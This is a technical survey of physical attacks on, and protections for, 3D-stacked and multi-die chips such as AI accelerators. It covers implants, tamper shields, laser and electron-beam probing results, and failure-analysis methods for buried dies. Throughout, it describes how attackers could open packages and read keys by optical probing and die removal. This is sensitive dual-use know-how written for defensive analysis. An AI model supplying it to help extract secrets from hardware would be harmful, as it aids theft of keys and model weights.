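An implant might not need a wire to its target. Aversa and Savidis (2024), whose work Semiconductor Engineering summarises, designed a hostile layer that draws its power from heat in the stack. Its generator produces 115 millivolts, which another circuit raises fivefold. A small coil then picks up changes in the magnetic field as the neighbouring die computes. Stacking would place such an implant right next to the circuit that stacking is supposed to protect.

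This threat differs from an owner opening an accelerator because the attacker has to reach the supply chain before assembly, which many buyers couldn't do. But the difficulty of inspection also affects licence enforcement, because an inspector checking that the licensing circuit is present and unaltered has to look through the same layers as one searching for an implant.

Split manufacturing gives each factory less information with which to plan a targeted implant, but it adds factories, and the plant that bonds the dies has to be trustworthy because it handles all of them. Another approach is to bond a trusted security circuit to an untrusted chip to monitor it for bad behaviour. Knechtel and colleagues warn that some of these designs depend on special connections inside the untrusted chip, which its maker could sabotage. They propose instead putting the security circuits in an active interposer,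 which has its own transistors, and routing all communication between chips through it. That would protect against a malicious chip, but someone who can probe the interposer could still read the data passing through it.

### Building the stack as a sensor

A plain second die doesn't react when somebody cuts into it. Designers can change this by running wires or circuits across the stack and having the chip check that they are intact. Cutting through the upper layers then triggers an alarm, and the chip can respond by shutting down or erasing its keys.

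Knechtel and colleagues make the most complete proposal, an all-round shield. It adds a layer of shield wiring to each exposed front side of their back-to-back stack, and TSVs around the edges join the two layers into a cage. Circuits inside the dies would operate the shield. The team argues that only a 3D chip can have a shield on every side, and notes that earlier researchers had dismissed back-to-back stacking as impractical without explaining why.

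Knechtel and colleagues didn't build the shield or test a model of it. In an accelerator, the shield would need openings for the power and signal connections, and heat from the die nearest the lid would have to pass through wiring and insulation to reach the heat sink. The researchers discuss neither problem. The shield might suit a small, cool security chip much better than a compute die that uses hundreds of watts.

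Briais, Caron and colleagues, in *3D Hardware Canaries*, fabricated part of a cage. Its wire follows a Hamiltonian path, a route that visits every point of a three-dimensional grid exactly once. A random route is harder for an attacker to predict and bypass. Closed routes exist only in some grids. If the points of a cube are coloured alternately, like the squares of a chessboard, each step changes colour, so a closed route needs equal numbers of both colours. This is impossible in a full cube with an odd number of points per side, because the total number of points is odd. For even cubes, the researchers' software joined many small loops into one large one, and routed a wire through 125,000 points in seconds on a laptop.

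In the full design, the wire becomes a "canary", a word that programmers already used for a test value that reveals when memory has been overwritten. Each grid point contains a small cryptographic circuit, Fᵢ, with its own key. The processor inside the cage sends a number m along the route and expects the answer

Fₙ(…F₂(F₁(m))…)

Cutting the wire or skipping a point should produce a wrong answer. The processor can also change the route between sessions, so a bypass that works once may fail later.

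The fabricated version was far simpler: a passive cage 26 µm wide, with six points along each side, over an 8-bit register in a 130 nm chip. Its wire was not connected to any transistors, so the cage could not detect anything. It showed that a factory could make such a structure, but a full canary of that size would need 216 cryptographic circuits to guard eight bits. The cage also used only the metal layers on the front of a single die. Briais and colleagues state that it does not prevent attacks from the back, and they suggest back-side metal or back-to-back stacking as possible remedies. One of the researchers, Guilley, now thinks the middle layers of a stack are almost impossible to reach.

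*Tamper sensor for 3-dimensional die stacking* (Lebuff, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) is a patent application for Xilinx, a chip company that AMD bought in 2022. It describes a design with the sensor in the top die and the alarm in the die below. The sensor is made of chains of memory cells that cover almost the whole top surface. The lower die sends a known series of bits through the chains and compares it with what comes back through the TSVs. If an attacker has cut or damaged some of the cells, the bits should no longer match.

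In the application, Lebuff and colleagues also view stacking differently from most of this literature. They write that thinner silicon and stacks of active dies have made physical attacks harder to prevent. Applicants have good reason to stress the problem their invention solves, and a patent claim does not prove that a device works. Still, engineers at a company with long experience of stacked chips did not treat a covering die as sufficient protection.

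### Metal on the back of a single die

The best measurements of a back-side barrier come from a single, unstacked die. *Si-Backside Protection Circuits Against Physical Security Attacks on Flip-Chip Devices* (Miki, Nagata and colleagues, 2020) describes a copper wire buried in the back of a flip chip. The team thinned the silicon to 40 µm, etched trenches about 10 µm deep and filled them with copper. The wire winds back and forth across the whole chip in stripes 15 µm wide, with 10 µm gaps. TSVs connect it to a detector among the transistors on the front.

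The detector sends less than 150 nanoamperes through the wire. If the wire breaks, the current stops, the voltage at the detector rises and a memory cell records the alarm. The detector takes up 300 µm², or 0.0025% of the chip's area. A single die could carry one shield in its front wiring and another in its back wiring, which also weakens the argument that only a 3D chip can have a shield on every side.

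The researchers ran three tests on a 130 nm chip that produced digital signatures:

- **Needle.** They touched the back of the chip with a needle and measured electrical noise while it was signing. On bare silicon, a pattern that depended on the key was clearly visible. With the copper in place, the power of the telltale signal fell by 26.4 decibels, a factor of about 440. Making the silicon much thicker, 350 µm instead of 40 µm, reduced it only by a factor of about two.
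- **Infrared laser.** A laser aimed at the copper had no measurable effect on the circuit below. Aimed at a gap between the stripes, it disturbed the voltage in the silicon, which could change stored data.
- **Cutting laser.** When a green laser cut the wire, the detector raised the alarm immediately.

The needle result supports the view that plain silicon is a poor barrier and metal a much better one. The infrared result is less reassuring for an accelerator. The stripes cover only 60% of the back, and the gaps are about ten times as wide as the light's wavelength, so light passes through easily. Miki and colleagues recommend placing the most important registers under the stripes. A designer could do that for a key, but hardly for model weights, which pass through the whole chip. The team used the laser to disturb the circuit rather than to read it, so the experiment doesn't directly test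 optical probing.

The test chip was small and drew about 22 milliamperes, so the experiment doesn't show how the wire would perform under a heat sink in a large accelerator. Copper conducts heat well, so the idea is more promising for hot chips than most enclosures are. But a modern compute die uses thousands of times as much power as the test chip, and at that power the thin insulating layer around the copper might impede cooling.

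### Attacks with the power off, and attacks with light

An attacker can do much of the cutting while the chip has no power. None of these alarms works then, because the circuit that checks the wire is also off. Miki and colleagues point out that their detector would find the break as soon as the chip restarts, and that an attacker has to restart it to probe or disturb a calculation. This protects a live secret if the chip checks the wire before loading the key, but it doesn't protect a static secret from an attacker who never intends to switch the chip on again.

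The attacker might also repair the damage before restoring power by laying a new conductor around the hole. To stop this, Miki and colleagues propose placing dummy wires at a high voltage between the real ones. An imprecisely placed conductor would touch a dummy wire and set off the alarm. They report no test of this defence, and an attacker whose ion beam can deposit very fine metal might avoid the dummy wires.

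| Design | What exists | Cut made with the power off | Response to light |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain second die | commercial products | none | no alarm; metal blocks some of the light |
| All-round shield | a proposal | not specified; a check at start-up could find it | no alarm described; metal would block some of the light |
| Hardware canary | a passive cage in one die | the full design could find it at start-up | no alarm described; the prototype leaves the back open |
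| Memory cells across the top die | a patent application | a check at start-up could find it | a strong laser might change bits; a weak probing beam probably would not |
| Buried back-side metal | a working single-die test chip | the detector finds it at start-up | no alarm; copper blocks the light, but gaps let it through |

Scott Best of Rambus told Semiconductor Engineering that a chip can derive its keys from tiny manufacturing variations in its shielding. This is one way to close the power-off gap, because cutting the shield changes the variations, and the key is lost even if the chip was off. The method would work on a single die or a stack, but it depends on the attacker damaging the shield.

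Light can pass between the wires of a shield without breaking any. Best mentions that some security chips include light sensors, which can reveal that someone has opened the package and put the chip under a microscope. But ordinary silicon sensors may miss longer infrared wavelengths, because silicon barely absorbs them. Researchers have also tested a different sensor against lasers, one that measures small changes in a circuit's delay.

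## Laser probing experiments on multi-die chips

The experiment that comes closest to probing a stack also tested those delay sensors. In *Evaluating Vulnerability of Chiplet-Based Systems to Contactless Probing Techniques*, Deric, Mitard and colleagues (2024) used a laser to read signals passing between the dies of a multi-die chip, then checked whether the chip could have detected the probing. They believe they were the first to try laser probing on such a chip. Its dies lay side by side with their backs exposed, so how far the result applies to a stack depends on how the method works.

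### How reflected light reveals a signal

Optical probing works because a transistor's electric fields and currents slightly change how the silicon around it absorbs and bends light. The brightness of the reflected infrared beam therefore varies slightly with the voltage. Lohrke, Tajik and colleagues, in *No Place to Hide*, put the change at about 100 parts per million and write that it is often roughly proportional to the voltage, so the detector's output follows the signal inside the chip, but with a lot of noise.

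Averaging removes much of the noise. If the chip repeats the same operation, the signal is the same each time while random noise partly cancels, so after N runs

signal-to-noise ratio ≈ √N × (ratio for one run)

If the noise in one run is ten times as strong as the signal, averaging 100 runs makes them equal, and averaging 10,000 runs makes the signal ten times as strong as the noise. The attacker needs a timing reference to line up the recordings and a chip that can be made to repeat the same operations. The owner of an accelerator can restart it as often as they like.

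To find the right spot, an attacker can make a frequency map. The beam scans an area while a filter keeps only the part of the reflected signal that varies at a chosen frequency, so only circuits switching at that frequency appear bright. Making the map requires no timing reference, and the map can sometimes reveal data directly. Lohrke and colleagues describe a chip that restarts at a steady rate and loads a key into its registers each time. The registers that receive a 1 change once per restart and appear on the map, unlike those that receive a 0, which never change.

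Another technique, laser logic state imaging, reads values that stay constant during the measurement. The attacker adds a small ripple of known frequency to the chip's supply voltage. According to *Chypnosis* (2025), transistors that are on pass this ripple into the reflected light, while those that are off give no significant signal. An attacker could use this to read a stored value such as a licence allowance.

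### Three dies with their backs exposed

Deric and colleagues used the AMD/Xilinx VU9P, a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), which is a chip whose owner can configure its logic after manufacture. It has three identical 16 nm dies lying front side down on a 65 nm silicon interposer. Micro-bumps connect the dies to the interposer, and 17,280 wires run between neighbouring dies. The researchers assumed an attacker who owns the chip and rents a commercial microscope from a failure analysis laboratory. The microscope they used themselves had a 1.3 µm light source.

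The researchers removed the heat sink, metal lid and thermal paste. They don't mention thinning or polishing the silicon. Without its heat sink, the chip idled at 65 to 75 °C, almost 40 degrees hotter than usual. To avoid overheating it, they moved much of the data collection to a second board. An attacker who only wants a key from an accelerator could limit the heat by leaving most of the chip idle.

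The researchers configured groups of oscillators at known places in the FPGA to serve as reference points. Switching transistors emit a few photons, so a sensitive camera could show which groups were running. The researchers then used frequency maps to locate individual circuits that they had set to switch at 100 MHz. Finding the chosen targets on an unknown chip took a couple of hours. After that, the researchers could recognise the columns of die-to-die circuits by sight within minutes.

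The best targets were the drivers, the transistors that push a signal from one die to the next. A driver has to charge a micro-bump and an interposer wire that may be several millimetres long, so designers make it much larger than the transistors in an ordinary register. On the frequency map, 24 drivers stood out far more clearly than 32 ordinary registers. The conference version of the paper by Deric and colleagues also gives signal-to-noise figures for the recovered waveforms:

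| Target | 5 runs averaged | 100 runs averaged |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary registers | 9.5 | 12.3 |
| Die-to-die drivers | 11.2 | 34.1 |

The figures have no stated unit, so they are better read as a ranking than as exact ratios. Ordinary registers were also readable, but finding the right point took longer, higher-resolution scans.

The experiment was easier than a real attack because the researchers read test signals they had generated themselves, not an unknown key, and could load helpful circuits into the chip. They argue that an attacker could prepare for a chip whose circuits can't be changed by comparing identical structures and feeding it chosen inputs, but they didn't try this.

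*Modulation to the Rescue* offers some support for that argument. The researchers tested a commercial Intel chipset that they could not reconfigure. They varied individual power supplies and used heat images and reflected laser light to record which regions responded. An attacker could therefore locate a security block that has its own supply, but would still have to read it.

### Can the chip notice the beam?

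An ordinary light sensor could miss a beam at 1.3 µm, but the beam warms the spot it hits, and warm circuits are slower. Deric and colleagues tried to detect this delay on a wire between two dies, using a second wire far away as a control. At the full laser power of 80 mW, the average delay difference between the two wires moved from −39.090 to −38.298 picoseconds, a change of 0.792 picoseconds.

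The first sensor shifted a clock in steps of 14.286 picoseconds, about 18 times as large as this change, and found the delay statistically from many readings. It also needed the wire to carry a test pattern, so the wire could not send data during a measurement. A second type of sensor, which left the wire free for data, registered the same beam as a dip of less than half its smallest step.

Temperature makes such a small change hard to interpret. The delay grew over about a second after the laser came on, and nearby logic can also warm a wire when it becomes active. The control wire cancels heating that affects the whole chip, but not heating near just one of the two wires. An attacker can also reduce the laser's power. The delay was roughly proportional to laser power, so a quarter of the power would cause a delay of only about 0.2 picoseconds. Large drivers give a strong enough signal to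 make probing at this lower power practical.

In *LaserEscape*, Monfared, Mitard and colleagues (2024) are much more optimistic, though the two papers share two authors. They tuned a tiny delay sensor so close to its limit that a little extra heat changes its output. Each sensor needs so little logic that a designer can put many of them around the sensitive circuits. They report that the sensors reliably detected optical probing on a 28 nm FPGA. When a sensor detects probing, the chip moves its key registers out of the beam or changes what its logic gates do.

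Both results may be right. Monfared and colleagues detected heat with small sensors next to ordinary logic, while Deric and colleagues measured the delay of a long, strongly driven wire on a chip made with a newer process. Neither team tested a sensor in an accelerator, where heavy computation constantly starts and stops and would probably cause false alarms. An accelerator's circuits are fixed, so it can't move its registers as an FPGA can. Monfared and colleagues suggest that a fixed chip could instead switch between spare copies of a circuit.

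### Masking the data with random bits

Because the sensors were unreliable, Deric and colleagues proposed making the averaging useless. The sending die generates a fresh random bit r for each data bit d and transmits

c = d ⊕ r

where ⊕ gives 0 if the two bits match and 1 if they differ. The receiving die, which also gets r, recovers the data as c ⊕ r. Even if an attacker makes the chip repeat the same data, r changes every time, so c averages to one half whether d is 0 or 1.

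The researchers did not build this scheme, and it has several weak points. The random bits must also travel between the dies, on wires that the designers would protect with sensors. To save wires, the same random stream would mask every data line, so an attacker could cancel the mask by comparing two lines in the same run, because c₁ ⊕ c₂ = d₁ ⊕ d₂. Deric and colleagues accept that reusing the stream would be poor practice for encryption, but say they only want to defeat averaging. The data is also unmasked inside both dies, so an attacker could target the registers there.

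Monfared and colleagues point out that masking, which uses random bits to hide data, fails if the attacker can halt the circuit, because the random value then stands still along with the data. *Real-World Snapshots vs. Theory* (2020) showed this on masked circuits for AES, a standard encryption method. One measurement captured the masked registers, so changing the random values between runs made no difference.

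A chip could try to detect an abnormal clock or voltage, but *Chypnosis* describes an attack that lowers the supply voltage and then reads static register contents in a 28 nm FPGA. AMD's *Undervoltage-based Static Side-channel Attacks (“Chypnosis”) on FPGAs* lists two 28 nm families as affected. It lists the UltraScale+ family, which includes the chip Deric and colleagues tested, as under investigation. The researchers who reported the attack tested a countermeasure that uses an asynchronous reset, which acts without waiting for the clock. AMD thinks this can work but has not confirmed that it does.

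### How fine a detail light can resolve

The smallest detail that a microscope can separate is roughly

d = λ / (2 × NA)

where λ is the wavelength and NA, the numerical aperture, describes how wide a cone of light the lens collects. The strongest lens available to Deric and colleagues had an aperture of 0.86, which gives 1.3 µm / (2 × 0.86), or about 0.76 µm.

In air, the numerical aperture can't exceed 1. A solid immersion lens avoids this limit by touching the silicon, where the wavelength is about 3.5 times shorter. *Comparative Study of E-beam and Optical Probing Approaches in Attacking the ICs* (Amini, Jatzkowski and colleagues, 2024) gives the best infrared resolution as about 0.2 µm with such a lens and 1 µm without one. Improving the resolution from 0.76 to 0.2 µm makes the spot's area about 14 times smaller.

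Both figures are small compared with the spacing of the connections between dies. At the 9 µm pitch of AMD's hybrid bonds, neighbouring connections are about 12 spot widths apart with a lens in air and 45 with the best lens. Micro-bumps are further apart, at 35 to 55 µm. An attacker should therefore be able to tell neighbouring connections apart with little trouble, provided each driver sits near its own bond pad.

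A 0.76 µm spot covers many transistors in a process such as "16 nm", even though that name no longer gives the size of any particular part. Optical probing can still work without imaging each transistor if there is a location where the target's signal is stronger than its neighbours' signals. Frequency filtering removes signals from neighbours that switch at a different rate. As processes shrink, more circuits fit under the same spot and lower supply voltages weaken the reflected signal.

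Amini and colleagues put the limit for optical techniques at around the 12 nm process. The compute dies in AMD's MI455X are made on a 2 nm process, far smaller than that. But the limit is probably not sharp, since a large driver can be visible in a process where ordinary registers are not. Shorter wavelengths would also help the attacker. Krachenfels and colleagues cite work from 2015 that probed chips with visible light through 10 µm of silicon. Silicon absorbs visible light strongly, so the attacker has to thin the die much further, and the light can disturb the circuit by freeing electrons.

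### From laboratory circuits to commercial chips

Lohrke and colleagues believe they were the first to use this kind of laser probing to attack a secure chip. They tested it on a 60 nm FPGA with a key-generation circuit they had built, so it was unclear whether the method would work on a commercial design they didn't know.

In *On the Power of Optical Contactless Probing*, Tajik, Lohrke and colleagues (2017) attacked the built-in encryption of a common 28 nm FPGA. They recovered the decrypted configuration data using a resolution of about 1 µm, without preparing the silicon. They estimated that an attacker would need less than ten working days to do the optical analysis and work out the relevant parts of the hardware.

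Some of the same researchers then targeted stored keys. In *Key Extraction Using Thermal Laser Stimulation*, Lohrke, Tajik and colleagues attacked the battery-backed key memory of Xilinx's UltraScale FPGAs. A laser heats the memory cells while the attacker monitors the supply current for changes. The researchers warn that any chip with the same common type of memory, SRAM, is vulnerable in principle. Krachenfels and colleagues later automated much of the search for secrets.

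Seifert, Paar and colleagues (2026), in *Leakback CRC*, attacked a reliability feature in AMD's 7-Series FPGAs that regularly rereads the configuration memory to look for errors. This rereading provides the repetition that optical probing needs. The team recovered the full circuit design from encrypted configuration data, but not data that changes while the chip runs, because the error check skips it. AMD's *Optical Probing of Readback CRC Bus* (2026) seems to describe the same weakness, although it credits different researchers. In September, AMD's *Optical Side-Channel Probing of the Internal Configuration Access Port* (2026) reported another attack on the same series, which reads configuration data after the chip has decrypted it. *FEAL* (2026) uses laser probing to observe instructions on two commercial microcontrollers and reconstructs from them what the firmware does.

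None of these experiments used a process newer than the 16 nm one that Deric and colleagues used. Since 2017, researchers have found more places to point the laser, but they have published much less evidence that it works on the processes used for today's accelerators. The reason could be that small transistors are hard to probe, or just that older FPGAs are cheaper and easier to study.

AMD responded to both 2026 attacks by saying that access to the back of the die falls outside the threat model for these products. It advises customers to keep the systems physically secure, and in its September notice it also recommends enclosures that detect tampering for higher-risk uses. This advice doesn't help when the attacker owns the chip.

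### Electron beams

Electron beams can resolve much smaller details than light. The beam knocks electrons out of the chip's surface, and the number that reach a detector depends on the voltage at the spot the beam hits. Parts of the circuit at different voltages therefore appear lighter or darker. Amini and colleagues say the method can resolve details of about 1 nm, although at the setting they used, the beam interacted with a region about 35 nm wide.

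One experiment compared optical and electron-beam probing on a programmable chip made on a much older 180 nm process. Optical signals were hard to separate from noise when the circuit switched at 100 kHz or slower. The electron beam picked up signals at 100 Hz and also showed values that weren't changing.

Electron-beam probing takes more preparation than laser probing. Light can cross hundreds of micrometres of silicon, but an electron beam only works very close to the transistors. Amini and colleagues thinned the die to 25 µm and then opened a small trench down to the insulation between the transistors. Thin silicon spreads heat poorly, and one of their thinned chips cracked and failed after being run several times. The chip also has to operate in a vacuum, where air cooling is impossible.

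Asadizanjani (2024), in *Electron Beam Probing (EBP)*, is less worried about preparation, which he writes has little effect on a circuit's performance. He also writes that electron beam probing resolves details 20 times finer than optical probing, and that an attacker could extract data from a chip below 7 nm in less than a few days. His article is an overview on a trade site, so the cracked chip is better evidence about the risks of preparation, at least for that way of thinning.

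*E-beam Probing for Hardware Security Assessment of Data Leakage in Microcontrollers* (2026) also suggests that electron beams can read data without averaging repeated measurements. Researchers exposed one of 256 parallel signal lines and read data from a microcontroller's flash memory during single operations. Masking that only defeats averaging would be weaker against such an attack, but the attacker would still have to learn the random bits used for masking from the same run. DFG's *OnE-Secure*, a German research project that began in 2024, aims to protect current chips against both optical and electron-beam probing.

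Electron beams may become more important because some new processes put the power wiring on the back of the die. The metal there would block much of the view that infrared probing relies on, even in a single-die chip. In a white paper for the instrument maker Thermo Fisher, Kirby and Gu list this change among those disrupting traditional failure analysis. Ke, Tsai and Lin (2025), in *Die Level Fault Isolation*, presented a poster on electron-beam probing of a device with back-side power made on A16, one of chip manufacturer TSMC's newest processes. Wiring on the back could do more to protect the outermost die from probing with light than putting another die underneath it.

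### What carries over to hybrid-bonded stacks

The results of Deric and colleagues apply best to the top die of a stack, such as a compute die in AMD's accelerators, because its back faces the lid, as in the dies they tested. The newer process used for AMD's compute dies would make individual registers harder to read, and any plain silicon above those dies could weaken the light, but neither effect comes from having another active die below.

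The experiment provides little evidence about reading a lower die, because the top die's metal blocks the view from above. None of the laser experiments described here included an attempt to read a die through another one.

Hybrid bonding may also remove the easiest target. The current a driver has to supply is roughly

I = C × V / t

where C is the capacitance of the connection, V the voltage and t the time allowed for switching. A hybrid bond is a few micrometres long, while an interposer wire can be several millimetres, so C should be much lower and the driver can be smaller. How much smaller is uncertain without published driver sizes for these links. Even if the drivers shrink to the size of ordinary transistors, the attacker is left with targets like the ordinary registers that Deric and colleagues could read with more effort.

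Stacking also changes where the remaining large drivers are. In a side-by-side accelerator such as Nvidia's Hopper, the exposed compute die sends signals to the memory across the interposer, probably using large drivers much like those in the experiment. In AMD's MI300 series, stacking hides this target from light because the memory interfaces are in the buried I/O dies. An attacker could still probe the registers of the exposed compute dies, but reading a whole model this way would be very slow because the beam follows one point at a time. A key of a few hundred bits is a much more realistic target.

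In the MI455X, the drivers for the external links are probably in the uncovered I/O dies, and they would have to be large because they send signals out of the package. If the chip encrypts traffic before it reaches those drivers, an attacker who reads them would get only encrypted data and would have to look for the key elsewhere.

A limited search of research preprints found no published laser attack on either the top die or a buried die of a hybrid-bonded logic stack. This is weak evidence that such stacks are safe, because the first laser experiment on any multi-die chip appeared only in 2024, and most researchers in this field work with FPGAs, which they can buy easily and configure as they like.

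## How failure analysts reach a buried die that must keep running

Failure analysts at chip companies also need to see inside buried dies. When a stacked chip fails, they have to find the defect, and some defects only show up while the chip runs. The analysts know the chip's layout, can write test programs for it and can ask its designers for help, so a die they can't reach will usually be even harder for an attacker to reach.

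Failure analysts face some constraints that attackers don't. An analyst may have only one failing chip and must open it without destroying the defect, while an attacker can buy several identical accelerators and ruin most of them while practicing. Analysts also need methods that work quickly on chip after chip. An attacker may need to succeed only once, so a technique too slow or unreliable for a company's laboratory could still be good enough to steal a key.

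### A phone processor under its memory

*Innovative FA hardware solution to enable system-level debug of 3D ICs* (Endrinal, Saujauddin and colleagues, 2026) describes how a team from Google and Delft University of Technology got a working view of a phone processor. A memory chip mounted directly on top of the processor completely blocked the view of its back side.

Google's engineers could already study most failures without the memory. A test machine feeds signals straight into the processor, so they grind off the memory and look through the silicon underneath. These tests catch more than 90% of defects, but some faults appear only when the phone runs real software. The processor then needs memory, because it gets its instructions from there. The engineers therefore had to remove the memory chip to see the processor and supply another to make it run.

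The team ground away the memory and the wiring layers beneath it, and thinned the processor's silicon to about 50 µm. This exposed the ends of the copper connections, close to the edge of the die, that had led up to the memory. A frame of fine spring pins pressed against these ends, and a small circuit card carried the signals to a replacement memory chip at the side. An opening in the frame left the whole back of the die visible. The pins were about 210 µm apart, and the team knew of no commercial product that could make contact at that spacing.

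The replacement memory worked, but slowly. It reached its highest data rate, 6.3 gigabits per second, in a training test, in which the memory interface adjusts its timing. The full range of software, up to the Android operating system, ran reliably only at 0.82 gigabits per second, the rate the phone uses while starting up. This type of memory can reach 10.67 gigabits per second, so the rebuilt system ran this software at less than a tenth of the possible speed. Endrinal and colleagues blame the longer and unequal wires to the memory's new position.

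Slow memory is a nuisance for an engineer looking for a fault that appears only under heavy load, but it would hardly matter to someone who wants a key, because the processor handles the same key at any speed.

The replacement hardware created a more serious obstacle to reading data. The frame and card form a wall about 6 mm high around the die, which leaves little room for a solid immersion lens, a lens that touches the silicon. Endrinal and colleagues write that laser probing needs this lens, so they largely lost the technique that reads signals most directly. They could still record heat and the faint light from switching transistors, and disturb circuits with a laser. In their case studies, they used heat and light to see which blocks were active or leaking current. That would help an attacker find a target, but the attacker would still have to read the data in it.

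An attacker might not need the special lens. Deric and colleagues read signals from 16 nm dies with a lens in air, although large drivers were much easier to find than ordinary registers. Endrinal and colleagues don't name their processor's manufacturing process and didn't try to recover any secret from it.

### Why a hybrid-bonded die is harder to replace

The phone processor's connections to the memory ran around its edge, so the engineers could restore them without covering the middle of the die. But hybrid bonds can lie anywhere across the face of a die, so wiring that reconnects them would cover the surface the analyst wants to see.

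There are also far too many hybrid bonds to contact with spring pins. At the 9 µm pitch of AMD's MI300A, the area needed for one of Google's spring pins would hold about 540 bonds. An attacker could try bonding on a fresh die instead, but it would block the view just as the old one did. The attacker would also have to make a used, partly ground-down surface almost perfectly flat and align the new die to within a fraction of a micrometre.

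Moving the upper die to one side also raises an electrical problem. The small drivers that are enough for a hybrid bond might be too weak to send a signal through several millimetres of wire at close to normal speed.

But the attacker may not need to replace the upper die. Google's engineers ground off the memory whenever the processor could run a test without it. Similarly, if a lower die loads its key before it needs anything from the upper die, an attacker could remove the upper die and still recover the key. The I/O dies in AMD's MI300A get their own power from below, but whether they would load any keys without the dies above them depends on their start-up sequence.

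A designer could make this much harder by having the lower die load a key only after it receives a correct reply from the upper one. Removing the upper die would then also keep the key from loading. This protection might add very little overhead, but the designer has to include it deliberately.

### Plasma around the dies of an accelerator

In *Physical Security Assessment of Advanced Packaging Structures*, Biswas, Varshney and colleagues used a gentler method to open an Nvidia Tesla P100, an AI accelerator without stacked logic. Its GPU die and HBM sit side by side on an interposer. The team came from the University of Florida and JIACO Instruments, a Dutch company that makes equipment for opening chips.

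Moulding compound, a hard mixture of epoxy and mineral particles, protects the dies in such a package. Acid removes it quickly but can corrode the micro-bumps and bond pads. Biswas and colleagues used a narrow jet of oxygen plasma, which reacts with the epoxy but has little effect on the metal and silicon. The plasma leaves the mineral particles behind, so the machine alternates etching with ultrasonic cleaning to remove them.

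The plasma cleared the compound around the dies, including in the narrow gap between the GPU and the HBM, where it exposed the surface of the interposer. The wires that carry signals across this gap run below that surface, so reaching them would mean removing more material. The plasma also did not expose the micro-bumps under the dies. It could in principle etch sideways through the epoxy around them, but in the P100 the space under the dies was too narrow for enough plasma to enter. Biswas and colleagues say that a focused ion beam can expose the micro-bumps but may damage the sample.

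The researchers report that the plasma did no damage, and their microscope images support this for the visible surfaces. But they don't report switching the chip on afterwards, and they list keeping it electrically active as future work. They also read no signals, so their warning that an attacker could intercept keys at the interposer is based on the access they gained and on other people's probing methods.

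The same plasma would be even less effective on a hybrid bond, which contains no epoxy for it to remove. The bond's insulator is usually an inorganic material such as silicon dioxide, which oxygen doesn't etch. Because the bond also leaves no gap, the plasma could clean the outside of a stack but couldn't get between the dies.

A solid joint may help an attacker who grinds from above, though. *High-res 3D X-ray microscopy for non-destructive failure analysis*, by Zulkifli, Zee and colleagues, describes an HBM stack whose silicon cracked and peeled away when analysts ground it down, because there was no epoxy to support it between the micro-bumps. A hybrid bond supports the die across its whole face, so grinding might damage it less.

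Analysts at imec, a Belgian research centre, reach hybrid bonds from above by removing the bulk silicon of the upper wafer over the area of interest, according to the magazine Electronic Device Failure Analysis (2026). They then scan a laser across the bonds, which remain electrically connected. Heat from the laser changes the electrical resistance at a partly broken bond. If a bond is completely broken, they measure capacitance instead.

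This is good evidence that someone can remove silicon over a hybrid bond without breaking the connection. But imec's samples are chains of connections made to test the bonding process, and two electrical contacts are enough to measure a whole chain. In an accelerator, the corresponding silicon contains the upper die's transistors, so removing it would leave the bonds in place but destroy the circuits that use them.

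Future bonds may also be too small for infrared microscopes to tell apart. In 2025, imec demonstrated bonds at a pitch of 250 nm, barely more than the finest detail these microscopes can resolve.

### A window through the metal

Memory makers face the same problem in taller stacks. *EOP Probing on Multi-Die Stacks* (2024), a patent application on electro-optical probing (reading transistors by reflected light), says that light may have a clear path only to the die nearest the back side. It proposes that designers leave a small area free of wiring in each die nearer the lens and line these areas up, so that light can pass through several dies to a chosen transistor and back.

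The application also deals with crowded transistors, whose reflections mix when the beam covers more than one. A designer can connect the target's signal to an extra transistor or diode placed about 150 to 250 nm from its neighbours, which is close to the best infrared resolution of about 200 nm. The analyst can then read the signal there.

The application includes no test results, and such a window takes up wiring space in every die it crosses. Still, the application supports the view that ordinary wiring blocks the light, since nobody would need to design a window if infrared could reach the lower dies without one. Logic dies generally have more levels of wiring than memory dies, so they should block at least as much. Gaps are unlikely to line up by accident through all those levels, partly because makers often fill empty areas with dummy metal to keep each level flat for polishing.

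Such a window would give an attacker the same view it gives the analyst. A maker could reduce the risk by opening windows only onto circuits that never handle secrets.

### Power wiring on the back of the die

Some newer processes block the light even without a second die, because they move the power wiring from the front of the die to the back. This leaves more room for signals and reduces the voltage lost on the way to the transistors. The maker thins the silicon behind the transistors until little remains, builds the metal wiring there, and supports the front with a plain carrier wafer.

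*Failure Analysis in the AI Era*, a set of slides by Nvidia vice-president Chambers, shows the resulting layers from the lid down: carrier silicon, signal wiring, transistors, and power wiring. The transistors now have metal on both sides. Chambers writes that flip chips and transparent silicon gave analysts more than twenty years of good optical access, but that metal on the back and stacked dies now block both the laser light going in and the faint light coming from the transistors.

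Analysts had already warned in a November 2023 roadmap summary in Electronic Device Failure Analysis that power wiring on the back of a chip would impede most optical methods. They added that the metal gates in newer transistors completely hide the channel, where current flows, although lasers might still work on the regions next to it. Lesly Endrinal, who led the phone study, told Semiconductor Engineering that "what we lose in advanced architectures is observability and controllability". Nitza Basoco of the test equipment company Teradyne said that many of the field's methods need a line of sight, so defects deep in a stack are increasingly hard to identify.

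Some light may still escape. *ISTFA 2025 Optical Fault Isolation, Test, and Diagnostics User Group* (Electronic Device Failure Analysis, 2026) describes a meeting of 75 participants at which engineers compared two types of infrared camera. Detectors sensitive to wavelengths of up to about 2,500 nm gave better images of chips with back-side power than the usual detectors, but cost more and needed more complicated optics. This result is hard to reconcile with Chambers's flat statement that the light can't get out. Perhaps enough light passes between the wires to show which area is active, though that would be far less useful to an attacker than reading one transistor.

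According to Chambers, electron beams can partly replace laser probing in these chips. One approach is to cut small holes down to the signal wires with an ion beam. Another is to expose the undersides of the transistors, which could reveal the state of a single transistor. But the power wiring and the package are in the way, and the chip needs both to run. Either way, the chip must run in a vacuum chamber with its test equipment and cooling attached. Chambers says preparing samples, feeding in test signals and cooling the chip all still need significant development.

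Moving the power wiring also removes an old obstacle for the attacker. The signal wiring, which faces the circuit board in an ordinary flip chip, now faces the lid, under carrier silicon that contains no circuits. The power connections stay underneath, where they can keep working. An attacker would lose the easy optical route but might gain a better route to the wires, at least those near the top.

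If an accelerator's outermost die has back-side power, its transistors have metal on both sides, and a key there is already hard to read with light. Moving the key to a lower die would then add less protection against lasers than it does today, though it would still put more material in the way of an ion beam.

### Locating faults without seeing them

When light can't get through, analysts use heat, magnetic fields, electrical pulses and X-rays, some of which can pass through a whole stack. These methods are good at finding defects, but recovering data with them is much harder.

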